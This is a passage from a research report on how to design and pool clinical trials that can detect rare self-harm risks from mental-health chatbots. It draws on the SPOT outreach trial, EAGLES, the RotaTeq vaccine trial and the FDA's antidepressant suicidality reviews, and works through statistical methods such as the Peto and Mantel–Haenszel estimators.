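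If the skills program caused the whole difference, it led to one additional person harming themselves for every 120 or so who were offered it. A trial of 200 people, 100 per group, would almost certainly have missed this. Over 18 months, the expected number of events would have been about four in the skills group and three in the control group. The trial would have had only about a 5% chance of finding a statistically significant increase, and about a 45% chance of finding no more events in the skills group than in the control group. If it had lasted eight weeks, like many chatbot trials, there would have been roughly an even chance of no events in either group.

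Even SPOT, with 368 events in the comparison, had only about a 58% chance of reaching significance at the threshold the investigators used if the true hazard ratio is 1.29. A result that barely reaches significance also tends to exaggerate the effect, so the true increase may well be smaller than 29%.

### Why the program may have done harm

The program might have caused more self-harm, or it might only have led hospitals to record more of it, because people in touch with a coach may be more willing to seek care after an injury or to admit that it was deliberate. Simon and Shortreed (2021), in *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*, describe two secondary analyses that addressed this question. One counted only self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, since people have less choice about seeking care for severe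 injuries. Its hazard ratio was 1.34 (confidence interval 0.94 to 1.91). The other added suspicious injuries that the records didn't confirm as self-harm, and its hazard ratio was 1.17 (0.97 to 1.41). Neither result is significant, but the first makes it unlikely that better recording explains the whole increase.

The investigators suggested that the program had discouraged people. The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) reports that in both programs, risk was highest among those who took part for less than three months and lowest among those who declined the offer. Someone who asks for help and gets a few videos may conclude that nothing will work. But people who were already getting worse may have been more likely to try the program and then give up. The trial can't separate the two explanations, because nobody knows who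 in the usual care group would have tried a program briefly and stopped. The care management group showed the same pattern without a clear overall increase in self-harm, so the pattern alone is weak evidence for discouragement.

The National Elf Service, a site that reviews mental health research, questioned why the team chose those four skills and suggested that teaching them outside the full treatment, with no in-person contact, might make them less effective or even harmful. Use of other mental health services was similar across the three groups, so the skills program probably didn't do harm by replacing other care. Simon told the NIH Collaboratory that the lack of real-time feedback was a problem because the team couldn't tell how patients were receiving its messages and shouldn't keep contacting people who find them unhelpful. A chatbot gets immediate feedback, although a user who feels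 let down may just close the app.

In an editorial published with the trial, Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon of Columbia University argued that the programs may have failed because of how they were delivered, not because of the treatments they were based on. This is a fair defense of DBT, but patients would have received the program as delivered. According to the psychiatrist David Gratzer, Stanley and Dixon also called the trial "likely underpowered" because most people with suicidal thoughts never harm themselves. But a trial's power depends mainly on its number of events, and SPOT had 540. Low power could explain a missed or overestimated effect, but it isn't a good reason to dismiss a significant increase in harm.

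SPOT is good but not conclusive evidence that a plausible, low-cost online program can increase self-harm. It is the closest precedent for a chatbot, although the program did not include one. Everyone in the trial had access to specialist care, a limit that SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* also notes.

### How the interim analysis went wrong

SPOT's safety board reviewed the data three times a year for signs of increased harm. Most trials judge suicide attempts one by one, but Simon and colleagues had decided against this because they expected several hundred, and only a comparison with usual care could show whether a program was causing more of them.

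However, an ethics board had ruled that the interim analyses could not include outcomes from people who actively refused a program. The usual care group had no such refusals, so the analysts removed people only from the two program groups. These people had the lowest risk of self-harm, so removing them made both programs look more dangerous than they were.

At the last interim analysis, the number of events crossed the threshold for concern. The analysts then had permission to add the refusers' outcomes, and the result fell back below the threshold. The board recommended completing enrollment, but the final analysis found a significant increase in events in the skills group.

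Simon and Shortreed concluded that interim analyses should include everyone who was randomized. They also noted that the team had no direct contact with the board and that data on suicide deaths arrived late. Even records of nonfatal attempts could take three months or more to arrive. A chatbot trial that relies on health records would have similar delays, so its board would always see an incomplete count of these events.

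### EAGLES: a safety trial the FDA required

Varenicline and bupropion help people stop smoking. After varenicline was approved in 2006, case reports and stories in the press and online described suicidal behavior in people taking it (Davies and Thomas, 2016, *The Food and Drug Administration and varenicline*). The FDA added its most prominent type of warning to the labels of both drugs. Later observational studies found no increase in risk, but doctors worried by the warning may have steered their most vulnerable patients toward nicotine patches, which would have made the drugs look safer. Most of the earlier randomized trials had not asked systematically about psychiatric events.

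The FDA therefore required the manufacturers to run a trial large enough to clarify the risk. *Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch in smokers* (Anthenelli, Benowitz and colleagues, 2016) reports the results of that trial, known as EAGLES. Investigators at 140 centers in 16 countries randomly assigned 8,144 smokers to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, with another 12 weeks of follow-up. Everyone also got dummy versions of the treatments they weren't assigned, so neither participants nor staff knew who was taking what.

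The main outcome was a composite of moderate and severe psychiatric events. Using this composite made the trial feasible with about 2,000 people per group, far too few to compare suicide rates. About half of the participants had a current or past psychiatric disorder, and the investigators analyzed them separately from the other participants.

| Participants | Varenicline | Bupropion | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
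|---|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric disorder | 1.3% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Psychiatric disorder | 6.5% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 4.9% |

If EAGLES had excluded people with psychiatric disorders, varenicline would have appeared to protect against psychiatric events. Among people with a disorder, an estimated 1.6 more per 100 had an event on varenicline than on placebo, though that difference could be due to chance (95% interval, 0.4 fewer to 3.6 more). The trial therefore made a large increase in psychiatric events unlikely but could not rule out a moderate one in the group that doctors worried about most.

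The FDA (2016) concluded that the psychiatric risk was lower than previously suspected but still present, especially in people being treated for mental illness. It removed the prominent psychiatric warning from varenicline's label. The conclusion about bupropion depends on which events a study counts. *Antidepressants for smoking cessation*, a Cochrane review, included psychiatric events of any severity and found that bupropion increases them, even though EAGLES supplied over 95% of the data. A chatbot trial that counted only severe events could likewise miss an increase in milder ones.

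Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, which sold the drugs, paid for EAGLES because the FDA required it. Makers of wellness apps face no similar requirement, but a company that wants to sell a chatbot as an authorized treatment could face one.

### A vaccine trial sized for one complication

RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes diarrhea. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 1999 after about 1 in 10,000 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a dangerous blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. Any company that wanted to license another rotavirus vaccine then had to show that its vaccine did not carry a similar risk. Merck paid for a trial of its vaccine, RotaTeq, that would enroll at least 60,000 infants and continue if it was still unclear whether the vaccine carried the risk.

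*Safety and Efficacy of a Pentavalent Human–Bovine (WC3) Reassortant Rotavirus Vaccine* (Vesikari, Matson and colleagues, 2006) reports a trial of 68,038 infants, half of whom got a placebo. Staff contacted parents at set times after each dose to ask about symptoms, and doctors who didn't know which infants had been vaccinated judged possible cases of intussusception. Within 42 days of any dose, there were six cases in the vaccine group and five in the placebo group. Adjusted for repeated looks at the data, the relative risk was 1.6, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4.

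That interval is too wide to show that the vaccine is harmless. The strongest evidence is that no vaccinated infant had a confirmed case in the 42 days after the first dose, when RotaShield had been most dangerous. By the rule of three, zero cases among about 34,000 infants puts the upper limit on the risk at roughly 1 in 11,000, just low enough to exclude a risk like RotaShield's.

Yih and colleagues later used US health records to estimate that RotaTeq causes about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses. At that rate, only half an extra case would have been expected in the trial. Researchers could therefore use the trial to answer the question it was built for, but they could detect the smaller risk only through follow-up after licensing.

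A short course of an infant vaccine is easier to study than a chatbot that people may use for months. Intussusception is also easy to recognize and has a low base rate over a few weeks. But Merck's trial was also large enough to show that the vaccine prevented about 95% of hospital and emergency visits for the main types of rotavirus. A large chatbot trial could likewise test whether the program reduces hospital care as well as whether it causes harm.

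### What a large chatbot trial could look like

The largest generative chatbot trial described earlier randomized about 1,000 people. No such trial on the scale of SPOT appears to be planned or under way yet.

Suppose a trial enrolls 40,000 adults, assigns half of them to a therapy chatbot and follows everyone for a year. A quarter of the participants report frequent suicidal thoughts and have a yearly self-harm rate of 2%, about the rate in SPOT. The rest have a rate of 0.25%, the rate of hospital stays for suicide attempts among people prescribed antidepressants. If the chatbot has no effect, we would expect about 138 events in each group. The trial would have about a 96% chance of detecting a 50% increase in risk and about a 64% chance of detecting a 30% increase.

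Enrollment has to be simple for a trial of this size to be affordable. A person could join by phone in a few minutes by answering a short questionnaire, confirming their identity and agreeing to let investigators look up their hospital and death records. The US has no single national set of hospital records. SPOT enrolled only people insured by the participating health systems, so that insurance claims would show care they received elsewhere. Even so, about 28% of them left the insurance plan or were otherwise lost to follow-up before 18 months. A trial in a country with national health registers would lose fewer people.

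Investigators should report deaths and severe injuries separately, as SPOT did, in case the chatbot makes people more willing to seek care for milder injuries. Surveys are a poor solution to this problem because having the chatbot may also affect who answers and what they disclose.

The control group should get an active control, such as a digital workbook with the same crisis contacts, so that both groups have something to use and equal access to emergency help. But a trial also needs a usual care group if the active control could do harm. If SPOT had compared only its two programs, the investigators would have seen 206 events with skills training and 172 with care management, and they couldn't have known whether skills training was harmful, care management was protective, or neither. Adding a third group of 20,000 would increase the hypothetical trial to 60,000 people.

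SPOT also shows why developers shouldn't go straight from a small trial to a very large one. Simon and Shortreed asked whether their field had skipped a step between studies of a few hundred motivated volunteers and a trial of tens of thousands of patients who hadn't sought help. For a chatbot, the missing step could be a trial of a few thousand people that measures suicidal thoughts, early dropout and reasons for quitting. It couldn't rule out an increase in suicide attempts, but before the company offers the program to 20,000 people, it might reveal that those who use it only briefly feel worse.

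### Non-use and other chatbots

SPOT shows how much non-use can dilute a harm. In the skills training group, 39% took part. If they had the same underlying risk as everyone else and the program harmed only them, a 29% increase in risk across the whole group would mean an increase of about 75% among participants.

However, Simon, Shortreed and DeBar (2021), in *Zelen design clinical trials*, warn against adjusting results this way. People who accept an offer differ from those who refuse it, and the invitation may upset or support people who never reply. SPOT measured the effect of offering the program, which a health system needs to know when deciding whether to offer it. A company deciding how to warn its users needs to know the effect of using the chatbot, so it should try to enroll trial participants who are likely to use it.

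Control participants' use of general assistants dilutes the comparison further. If a therapy chatbot raises its users' risk by half but only 60% of the chatbot group uses it, the group's average risk rises by 30%. The trial then needs about 456 events to detect the increase, compared with 191 if everyone in the group used the chatbot. If 30% of the control group uses an equally risky general assistant, the control group's average risk also rises, by 15%. The chatbot group's risk is then only 13% higher than the control group's, and the trial needs about 2,100 events. This assumes that nobody in the chatbot group uses a general assistant.

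Investigators can't realistically forbid participants to use ChatGPT for a year, but they can regularly ask a random sample from each group which assistants they use and what for. They can also recruit more people to allow for the overlap in chatbot use between the groups. A null result would still be useful to someone choosing between a therapy chatbot and what people already do.

### Randomizing the invitation

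SPOT is a version of the Zelen design, which the statistician Marvin Zelen proposed in 1979. Investigators randomize people first and then ask for consent only from those offered the new treatment. The control group may never learn about the study. The design avoids disappointing people who don't get the treatment, and it includes people who would never volunteer for a trial.

Randomizing invitations is inefficient if few people accept. Suppose a health system has 500,000 eligible patients, 10% of them would use a chatbot if offered it, and the chatbot doubles a yearly risk of 0.25%. If the system invites a random half of the patients, the risk across the invited group rises by only 10%, and investigators have about a 41% chance of detecting the increase. If they instead identify the 50,000 willing patients and randomize only them, the chance is about 99%.

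Ethical approval is also harder to justify for a chatbot trial. US rules allow investigators to randomize people without consent only if this adds no more than minimal risk, and Simon, Shortreed and DeBar say this usually requires the treatment's risks to be reasonably well established. SPOT's investigators distinguished the patients' existing risk from any risk the study added. They argued that both programs were based on effective treatments, that nobody had to accept them, and that people in usual care would get the same care as they would have outside the study. The argument was reasonable at the time, but one of the programs then appeared to increase self-harm. Investigators testing whether a chatbot causes suicide attempts would find it hard to assure an ethics board that its risk is minimal.

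*Exceptions to the rule of informed consent for research with an intervention* reports that critics consider it unethical to observe people who don't know they are in a randomized study. Asking for consent in two stages avoids much of this problem. *The adapted Zelen was a feasible design to trial exercise* describes a study in which people with a blood cancer first agreed to join a long-term lifestyle study. Investigators then randomized them and asked for a second consent only from those offered an exercise program. In a chatbot study, everyone could first agree to follow-up through their health records, and investigators would still count people who later declined the chatbot. At the first stage, investigators would need to tell participants that some of them might be offered new programs at random.

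### Staggered rollouts and comparisons of versions

A health system that has already decided to introduce a chatbot can still randomize the order in which clinics get it. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic starts without the chatbot and a few switch each month until all have it. Investigators compare clinics that have switched with those still waiting, and compare each clinic with its own results from before the switch.

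Patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes, so a trial that randomizes clinics needs more patients than one that randomizes individuals. In a simple comparison of clinics with 1,000 patients each, a correlation of 0.001 between outcomes at the same clinic doubles the number needed. Comparing each clinic with its own past offsets part of that increase.

Timing is a bigger problem, because investigators observe the chatbot in use mostly late in the study, when more people may also be using general assistants or a new version of the model may be in use. Investigators can adjust for changes that affect all clinics equally, but not easily for those that affect some more than others. Once every clinic has switched, no control group remains for studying harms that develop slowly. A staggered rollout is still much better than introducing the chatbot everywhere on the same day.

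A company can also randomly assign its users to different versions of a model. Software companies routinely test new features this way, so it costs little and can involve very large numbers of people. If the harm occurred at a yearly rate of 0.25%, detecting a 10% relative increase between versions would take about 2.6 million users followed for six months. A trial that large would be difficult for any health system but feasible for the company behind a popular assistant.

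Comparing versions can show that a new version is more dangerous than the old one, but if both are equally harmful, the comparison will show no difference. The Woebot trial, which compared generative and scripted chatbots, had the same limit. Companies also rarely have access to their users' hospital records, so without consent to record linkage they can compare only what people type. And if a company already has good reason to think one version is safer, it shouldn't keep a random half of its users on the other just to measure the difference. This method is best suited to an update that might be either safer or more dangerous. The company could release it to a random tenth of consenting users first and keep the others on the old version long enough to compare hospital records.

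### Whether to enroll people at high risk

The obvious objection to enrolling people with suicidal thoughts is that the trial might contribute to their deaths. A person in crisis may not be able to weigh that risk calmly, and investigators who suspect a chatbot is dangerous shouldn't give it to the people it is most likely to hurt. Even EAGLES, which deliberately enrolled people with psychiatric disorders, required them to be clinically stable and excluded anyone at high risk of suicidal behavior.

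People excluded from a trial can still use the chatbot. Suppose a million people use it, a tenth of them have frequent suicidal thoughts, and self-harm rates are the same as in the hypothetical trial. That tenth would account for about 2,000 of the 4,250 self-harm events expected each year. If the chatbot raised their risk by 29%, it would cause about 580 more, and a trial that excluded them would detect none of this harm. The trial would also have less power. Even if the trial of 40,000 replaced the high-risk quarter of its participants with other people, its chance of detecting a 50% increase in risk would fall from 96% to about 60%.

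Everyone in the trial should keep their usual treatment and get the same crisis contacts and safety plan, which makes enrolling people at risk easier to defend. The consent form should state plainly that the trial is partly meant to find out whether the chatbot increases self-harm. When designing SPOT's outreach, Simon and colleagues consulted people who had survived suicide attempts, which helped them decide how often to contact people who didn't reply.

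The trial can also begin with people at lower risk, then add a few hundred at higher risk and pause while the safety board reviews their symptoms and conversations. If the board finds no signs of harm, the trial can enroll more. Anyone in immediate danger should get emergency care and could be invited to join once they are stable. This design would still miss the period when people are in the most danger, but it would include many people whom current chatbot trials exclude.

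## Combining many small trials

A chatbot trial with tens of thousands of participants may be years away, but researchers already run many small ones. A meta-analysis combines the results of separate trials, so one or two events in each can add up to enough for a useful comparison. The best precedent is from the FDA, which pooled hundreds of antidepressant trials to find out whether the drugs make some people suicidal, and changed their labels based on the results.

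### How 24 trials revealed a risk in young people

In 2003, trials of the antidepressant paroxetine in children raised concern that the drug might lead to suicidal thoughts and attempts. The FDA asked manufacturers to search their trials in children and adolescents for such events. *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (Pies, 2026) reports that across 24 short trials with over 4,400 patients, 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% of those on a placebo. None of the patients died by suicide, according to *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants*.

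The average trial had about 180 patients. If the true rates are 4% on the drug and 2% on placebo, a trial of that size would have, on average, about four affected patients in the drug group and two in the placebo group, and only about a 12% chance of finding a significant difference. Combining all 4,400 patients, split evenly between the two groups, raises that chance to about 97%. Only one of the trials showed a significant increase on its own.

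Other researchers pooled overlapping sets of pediatric trials. *Effects of somatic treatments on suicidal ideation and completed suicides* lists estimates of 1.58, 1.67 and 1.70 for the relative increase, all statistically significant. The absolute increase varies more. The FDA's figures imply one extra affected patient for every 50 treated, while another analysis in the same list estimates one for every 143.

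### Why experts had to reclassify the events

The FDA couldn't simply count the events in the companies' databases, because investigators had recorded them inconsistently. One investigator might record an overdose as a suicide attempt and another as an accidental injury. When each trial has only a handful of events, a few such choices can create an apparent risk or hide a real one.

The FDA therefore worked with Kelly Posner and other researchers at Columbia University on the Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment, a system for classifying events from written case descriptions (Institute of Medicine, *CNS Clinical Trials*, 2010). The Columbia experts didn't know which patients had taken the drug. If they had known, they might have been quicker to classify an ambiguous overdose as a suicide attempt when the patient was on an antidepressant.

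Stone, Laughren and colleagues (2009), in *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults*, describe how the FDA adapted the method for a much larger review. Companies searched their records for fragments of words such as "overdos-", "cut" and "gas." This also turned up irrelevant events, such as epigastric pain, so FDA staff checked the ones the companies discarded. For each remaining event, the company prepared a case description without details that might reveal the treatment. Three trained raters independently put it into one of seven categories:

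- suicide;
- suicide attempt;
- preparation for an imminent attempt;
- suicidal thoughts;
- self-injury with unknown intent;
- a death with too little information to classify;
- a nonfatal event with too little information to classify.

Raters who disagreed discussed the case with a fourth rater. If they still disagreed, they put it in one of the last two categories. Participants with several events counted once, under the most serious. The companies organized these ratings themselves, which is less independent than using a single outside panel. The method also can't recover events that nobody recorded. Investigators in these trials had found adverse events by asking general questions, much as in the Limbic trial.

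### Different results at different ages

The adult review covered 372 trials and 99,231 people, who contributed 15,505 person-years. The trials recorded eight suicides, 134 suicide attempts, ten cases of preparation without an attempt and 378 people with suicidal thoughts alone. The odds ratio for any of these was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.02). An odds ratio divides the odds of an event in the treated group by the odds in the control group, and for rare events it is almost the same as a risk ratio.

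Stone and colleagues found that the effect varied greatly with age among the 77,207 people in trials for psychiatric conditions. This made the previous result less reassuring than it would have been alone.

| Age | Odds ratio, suicidal thoughts or behavior | Odds ratio, suicidal behavior only | People with suicidal behavior, drug | People with suicidal behavior, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.62 (0.97–2.71) | 2.30 (1.04–5.09) | 32 of 4,780 | 8 of 2,621 |
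| 25 to 64 | 0.79 (0.64–0.98) | 1.03 (0.68–1.58) | 69 of 41,331 | 34 of 22,126 |
| 65 and over | 0.37 (0.18–0.76) | 0.06 (0.01–0.58) | 1 of 3,907 | 7 of 2,397 |

The paper's abstract gives 0.87 instead of 1.03 for suicidal behavior at ages 25 to 64. The detailed results show that 0.87 is the figure for everyone aged 25 and over.

Only 8% of participants in the review were under 25, so the overall average mostly reflected older people. The finding for young adults is based on only 40 people with suicidal behavior. It is still fairly credible because the investigators had planned to look at this group if they found no increase among adults as a whole, and because it fits the pediatric result.

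The table also supports Pies's complaint that researchers in this field often merge suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts into one measure. Among people aged 25 to 64, antidepressants appeared to reduce the merged outcome by about a fifth but made no clear difference to suicidal behavior. A chatbot that relieved many people's suicidal thoughts but caused a few attempts could likewise look safe on a merged measure.

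Even this review could say little about deaths. With only eight suicides, the odds ratio was 2.13, with an interval from 0.41 to 10.99.

Pooling trials can also clear a product of a suspected harm. Individual trials of GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, had too few suicidal events for the FDA (2026) to estimate the risk well. The agency pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials covering 107,910 patients, found no increase in risk, and asked the makers of Wegovy, Saxenda and Zepbound to remove a warning about suicidal behavior. The announcement doesn't give the number of events, so readers can't tell how large an increase the analysis ruled out.

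### Trials with few events or none

Many of the adult antidepressant trials had one event or none, which standard methods handle poorly. If a trial has three events in the chatbot group and none in the control group, its odds ratio is infinite. If neither group has any events, the odds ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The five invented chatbot trials below include both problems.

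| Trial | Events in chatbot group | Events in control group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 150 people | 0 of 150 |
| 2 | 2 of 200 | 1 of 200 |
| 3 | 2 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 4 | 4 of 400 | 1 of 200 |
| 5 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

None of the five trials shows a significant difference. The simplest way to combine them is to add up the columns, which gives 11 events among 1,050 chatbot users and 2 among 850 controls, but this compares people across trials and so undermines the randomization. Trial 4 gave the chatbot to two thirds of its participants. If it also recruited sicker people than the other trials, the combined chatbot group would be sicker than the combined control group before anyone used the software. Better methods compare the groups within each trial first, then combine the results.

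The Peto method asks how many events the chatbot group would have had if the chatbot made no difference. In trial 1, half of the participants got the chatbot, so the expected number is half of three, or 1.5. In trial 4, it is two thirds of five, or 3.3. If O is the observed number in the chatbot group, E is the expected number and V is the variance of O, then:

ln OR = Σ(O − E) / ΣV

Across all the trials, the chatbot groups had 11 events when 7.3 were expected, an excess of 3.7. The variances add up to 3.1, so ln OR is about 3.7/3.1, or 1.19, and the odds ratio is about 3.3.

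The Mantel–Haenszel method uses four counts from each trial: chatbot users with the event (a) and without it (b), and control participants with it (c) and without it (d). With N people in the trial, the pooled odds ratio is:

OR = Σ(a × d / N) / Σ(b × c / N)

A zero in one trial is not a problem because the method sums across trials before dividing. For these five trials, the result is 4.82/1.155, or about 4.2.

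Another common approach adds 0.5 to each of the four counts in any trial with a zero, calculates each trial's odds ratio, and averages the logarithms of those ratios, giving more weight to more precise trials.

| Method | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up the columns | 4.5 | 0.99–20 |
| Mantel–Haenszel | 4.2 | 0.94–19 |
| Peto | 3.3 | 1.07–10 |
| Adding half an event, without trial 5 | 3.0 | 0.83–11 |
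| Adding half an event, with trial 5 | 2.7 | 0.79–9 |

Only the Peto result is statistically significant, so a researcher who chose the method after seeing the data could report either a proven harm or an inconclusive result. The Peto method works well when events are rare, the groups are about the same size and the effect is modest, but it tends to be inaccurate when the groups are very unequal or the effect is large. Adding half an event is usually the worst choice for rare harms. If trial 5, which had no events, had 300 chatbot users and 100 controls, this method would give it an odds ratio of 0.33, wrongly implying that the chatbot reduced the odds of harm by two thirds.

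The Peto and Mantel–Haenszel odds ratios ignore trial 5. That is reasonable for a ratio, but 200 chatbot users without an event are evidence that the absolute risk is low. The Mantel–Haenszel estimate of the risk difference is about ten extra events per 1,000 users if trial 5 is excluded and eight if it is included. For bupropion in the adult antidepressant review, the odds ratio was 1.35, suggesting more cases, but the estimated risk difference was 0.5 fewer cases per 1,000 people. Neither result was close to statistically significant.

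Reviewers should choose their main method in advance and report whether other methods give similar results. Stone and colleagues tried several, including exact, Mantel–Haenszel and Bayesian methods, and got similar results for their main analyses. With fewer events, the results depend more on the starting assumptions. *Suicide attempts in clinical trials with paroxetine randomised against placebo* (Aursnes, Tvete and colleagues, 2005) pooled 16 trials with seven suicide attempts on paroxetine and one on placebo. The probability that the drug raised the rate of attempts was 0.90 under a pessimistic starting assumption about the drug, and somewhat lower under two more neutral ones.

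### How many chatbot trials it would take

McFadyen and colleagues randomized 540 people in the Limbic trial and followed them for six weeks, or about 62 person-years. The adult antidepressant trials had 142 suicides and suicide attempts in 15,505 person-years, a rate of about 9.2 per 1,000 person-years. At that rate, a trial of Limbic's size and length would have an average of 0.57 such events. Reaching the 65 events needed to detect a doubled risk would take about 114 such trials, with about 62,000 participants in total.

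If the chatbot doubled the risk, events would accumulate faster. But Limbic assigned three people to the app for every two in the control group. Detecting a doubling with that split takes about 87 events, which would still require almost 100 trials. If Limbic's exclusion of people at risk of self-harm cut the event rate to a third, reaching 65 events would take about 340 trials.

Counting every kind of serious adverse event would reduce the number of trials needed. *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care* reports a trial in which 39 of 691 people had at least one serious event over two years. At that rate, about 37 trials of Limbic's size would be enough. But 40 of the 49 serious events in that trial involved hospital stays, and investigators judged 48 of the 49 unrelated or unlikely to be related to the treatment. A doubling of suicide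 attempts could easily go unnoticed in that total.

Longer follow-up is a better solution. If each trial followed its participants for a year, about 13 trials could produce 65 suicides and suicide attempts. That may be optimistic, because *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* warns that yearly rates calculated from short trials are too high. If the true yearly rate is half as high, it would take about 26 trials.

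### What prevents pooling now

Most trials of mental health apps don't report adverse events, and these omissions can bias a pooled result. If the investigators in trials 1 and 3 of the invented table decided that the events were unrelated to the chatbot and didn't publish them, the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, calculated from the remaining trials, would fall from 4.2 to 2.0.

The FDA could avoid this problem with antidepressants because it already had records of nearly all company-sponsored trials in the US and could check the companies' submissions against them. A review of journals would have missed most of the evidence, because most of the adult trials were unpublished and the published papers seldom mentioned suicidality. Makers of wellness chatbots don't have to give a regulator comparable records.

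Chatbot trials that do report safety results often count different things. For example, a pooled analysis cannot add Therabot's staff interventions to the events that Limbic's users described in a survey. Reclassifying the events afterward would help only if the investigators had kept descriptions of them.

The control groups differ too, from waiting lists to workbooks, group therapy and a scripted chatbot. Pooling them would produce an average that doesn't reflect a choice anyone actually faces. Participants' use of other chatbots also blurs the comparison. In the Woebot trial, Campellone and colleagues found that 80% of participants already used AI when they joined.

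Pooling can't make up for short follow-up either, since even a hundred six-week trials would miss a harm that takes months to appear.

The trials also test different chatbots, and a pooled average can hide one dangerous chatbot among several safe ones. If one of five equally common chatbots doubles the risk and the others have no effect, the average risk rises by only 20%, which takes about 940 events to detect. Reviewers can analyze each chatbot separately, but then each has few events. In the adult antidepressant review, the odds ratios for individual drugs of the same class ranged from 0.51 for sertraline to 2.44 for escitalopram, and some of that spread could be chance.

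### A shared event form and shared data

Investigators could solve several of these problems by agreeing on one event form before their trials start. In 2010 the FDA recommended that all trials in psychiatric populations use a questionnaire that corresponds to the Columbia categories, according to *Suicide related events and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder treatments*. One such questionnaire is the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale. The trials in that paper predated the scale, so the researchers had to classify events afterward from clinical reports.

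A form for chatbot trials should record what happened and when, in enough detail for outside experts to classify the event without knowing the person's trial group. It should also record the chatbot and model version, when the person last used it, and how investigators learned of the event. Reviewers could then exclude events that were discovered only through chats. Every trial should submit the form, even if it had no events, so that readers can tell a true zero from a missing report.

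Investigators should also share data on each participant, including those who had no event. Stone and colleagues could find the difference by age only because they had each person's age and outcome. With similar data from chatbot trials, researchers could check whether people with earlier suicidal thoughts fare worse, or whether harm is concentrated in the first weeks or among users of one model. An independent group should hold the data, because transcripts and dates can identify people even without their names.

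### The dispute over the antidepressant warning

In October 2004, the FDA announced a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts and behavior in children and adolescents taking antidepressants. It later extended the warning to young adults after a review of adults found about five extra cases per 1,000 people aged 18 to 24, according to Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants*. People still disagree about whether the warning led to fewer deaths or more.

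Critics say the FDA's warning frightened families and doctors away from treatment. A 2009 study described in The Hospitalist found that new diagnoses of depression in children fell sharply after the warning, with primary care doctors diagnosing 44% fewer cases. A systematic review by Soumerai and colleagues, cited by Pies, found less mental health care after the warnings, and more suicide deaths and poisonings with psychiatric drugs. The Cato Institute, a think tank, argued in 2026 that the FDA's decision appears to have increased the risk of youth suicide.

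Defenders point to the randomized evidence. *Duty to Warn* cites a pooled odds ratio of 1.71 for suicidality in young people, with a similar increase in agitation or hostility. The UK medicines regulator announced in October that it will make its own warnings more prominent by adding a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts and behavior to patient leaflets, and said its aim was not to discourage use (MHRA, 2026). Critics can cite a pooled analysis of nine trials in 1,673 patients, described in The Hospitalist, that found no increased risk. But an analysis of that size would have about a one in three chance of missing a rise from 2% to 4%.

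The evidence for a short-term increase in suicidal thoughts and behavior among young people is stronger than the evidence that the FDA's warning caused deaths. The evidence for the increase comes from randomized trials, while the evidence about deaths depends heavily on population-wide trends, which many other things can affect. However, the trials lasted only weeks, so they can't show whether treatment prevents suicide over several years. The FDA could have been right about the risk and still have caused harm if its warning led many people to go without care.

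A warning about a therapy chatbot could have similar side effects. Some people would turn to a clinician, but others would use a general assistant or get no help. Regulators should state the size of the risk in absolute terms and specify the age group and events it concerns. They should also decide beforehand how to measure the warning's effects on self-harm and use of other care. An app can show the warning to randomly chosen groups of users a few weeks apart, which would give regulators the comparison group they never had for antidepressants. If the evidence of harm is already strong, everyone should see the warning at once.

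## Chat logs, symptom scores and simulated patients as proxies

Pooling enough trials of a chatbot can take years, and by then the company may have replaced the model several times. Many researchers therefore measure a proxy that is more common than a suicide attempt, such as a worse depression score, a flagged message or an unsafe reply to a simulated user. In pooled trials, symptoms worsened in 6.7% of app users. A trial needs about 310 people per group, roughly the size of Limbic's app group, to detect a doubling of that rate, compared with 4,700 per group to detect a doubling of suicide attempts from 0.5%.

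### What a proxy has to predict

A good proxy must identify people who are likely to come to harm, and any change a chatbot causes in it must also predict a change in the harm itself.

Suppose investigators randomly assign 10,000 people with depression to a generative chatbot and 10,000 to a scripted one, and 1,000 people in each group have suicidal thoughts. The generative chatbot is easier to talk to, so 600 of the 1,000 mention those thoughts, compared with 300 in the scripted group. Fifty people in each group attempt suicide. The generative chatbot's logs show twice as many people mentioning suicidal thoughts, but it has caused no extra attempts. If some of the people who opened up then got help, attempts might even fall while mentions rose. A chatbot that responded coldly could discourage users from mentioning suicide, so mentions in the logs would fall even as people got worse.

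People choose whom to tell about suicidal thoughts. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided hers to the chatbot before her death, but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. A count based on her therapist's notes would have missed what she told the chatbot.

Researchers have rarely been able to test whether suicidal thoughts are a valid proxy for suicide. In *Is Suicide Ideation a Surrogate Endpoint for Geriatric Suicide?*, Links, Heisel and Quastel reviewed 19 articles for evidence that treatment changes suicidal thoughts in older people and that this change lowers the suicide rate. Six articles supported the idea, one did not, and 12 had too little information to test it.

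Suicidal thoughts and suicidal behavior may also respond differently to the same treatment. A safety plan is a personal list of warning signs, coping steps and people to call. *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention* (2021), a meta-analysis, found that patients who received this kind of help had a 43% lower risk of suicidal behavior but no significant change in suicidal thoughts. A trial that measured only thoughts would have missed the benefit. However, the National Elf Service notes that only three studies with 283 participants measured thoughts, so the meta-analysis could easily have missed an effect on them. In a letter published under the same title, the psychiatrist Allan House (2022) called the reviewers "too sanguine" about the effect on behavior.

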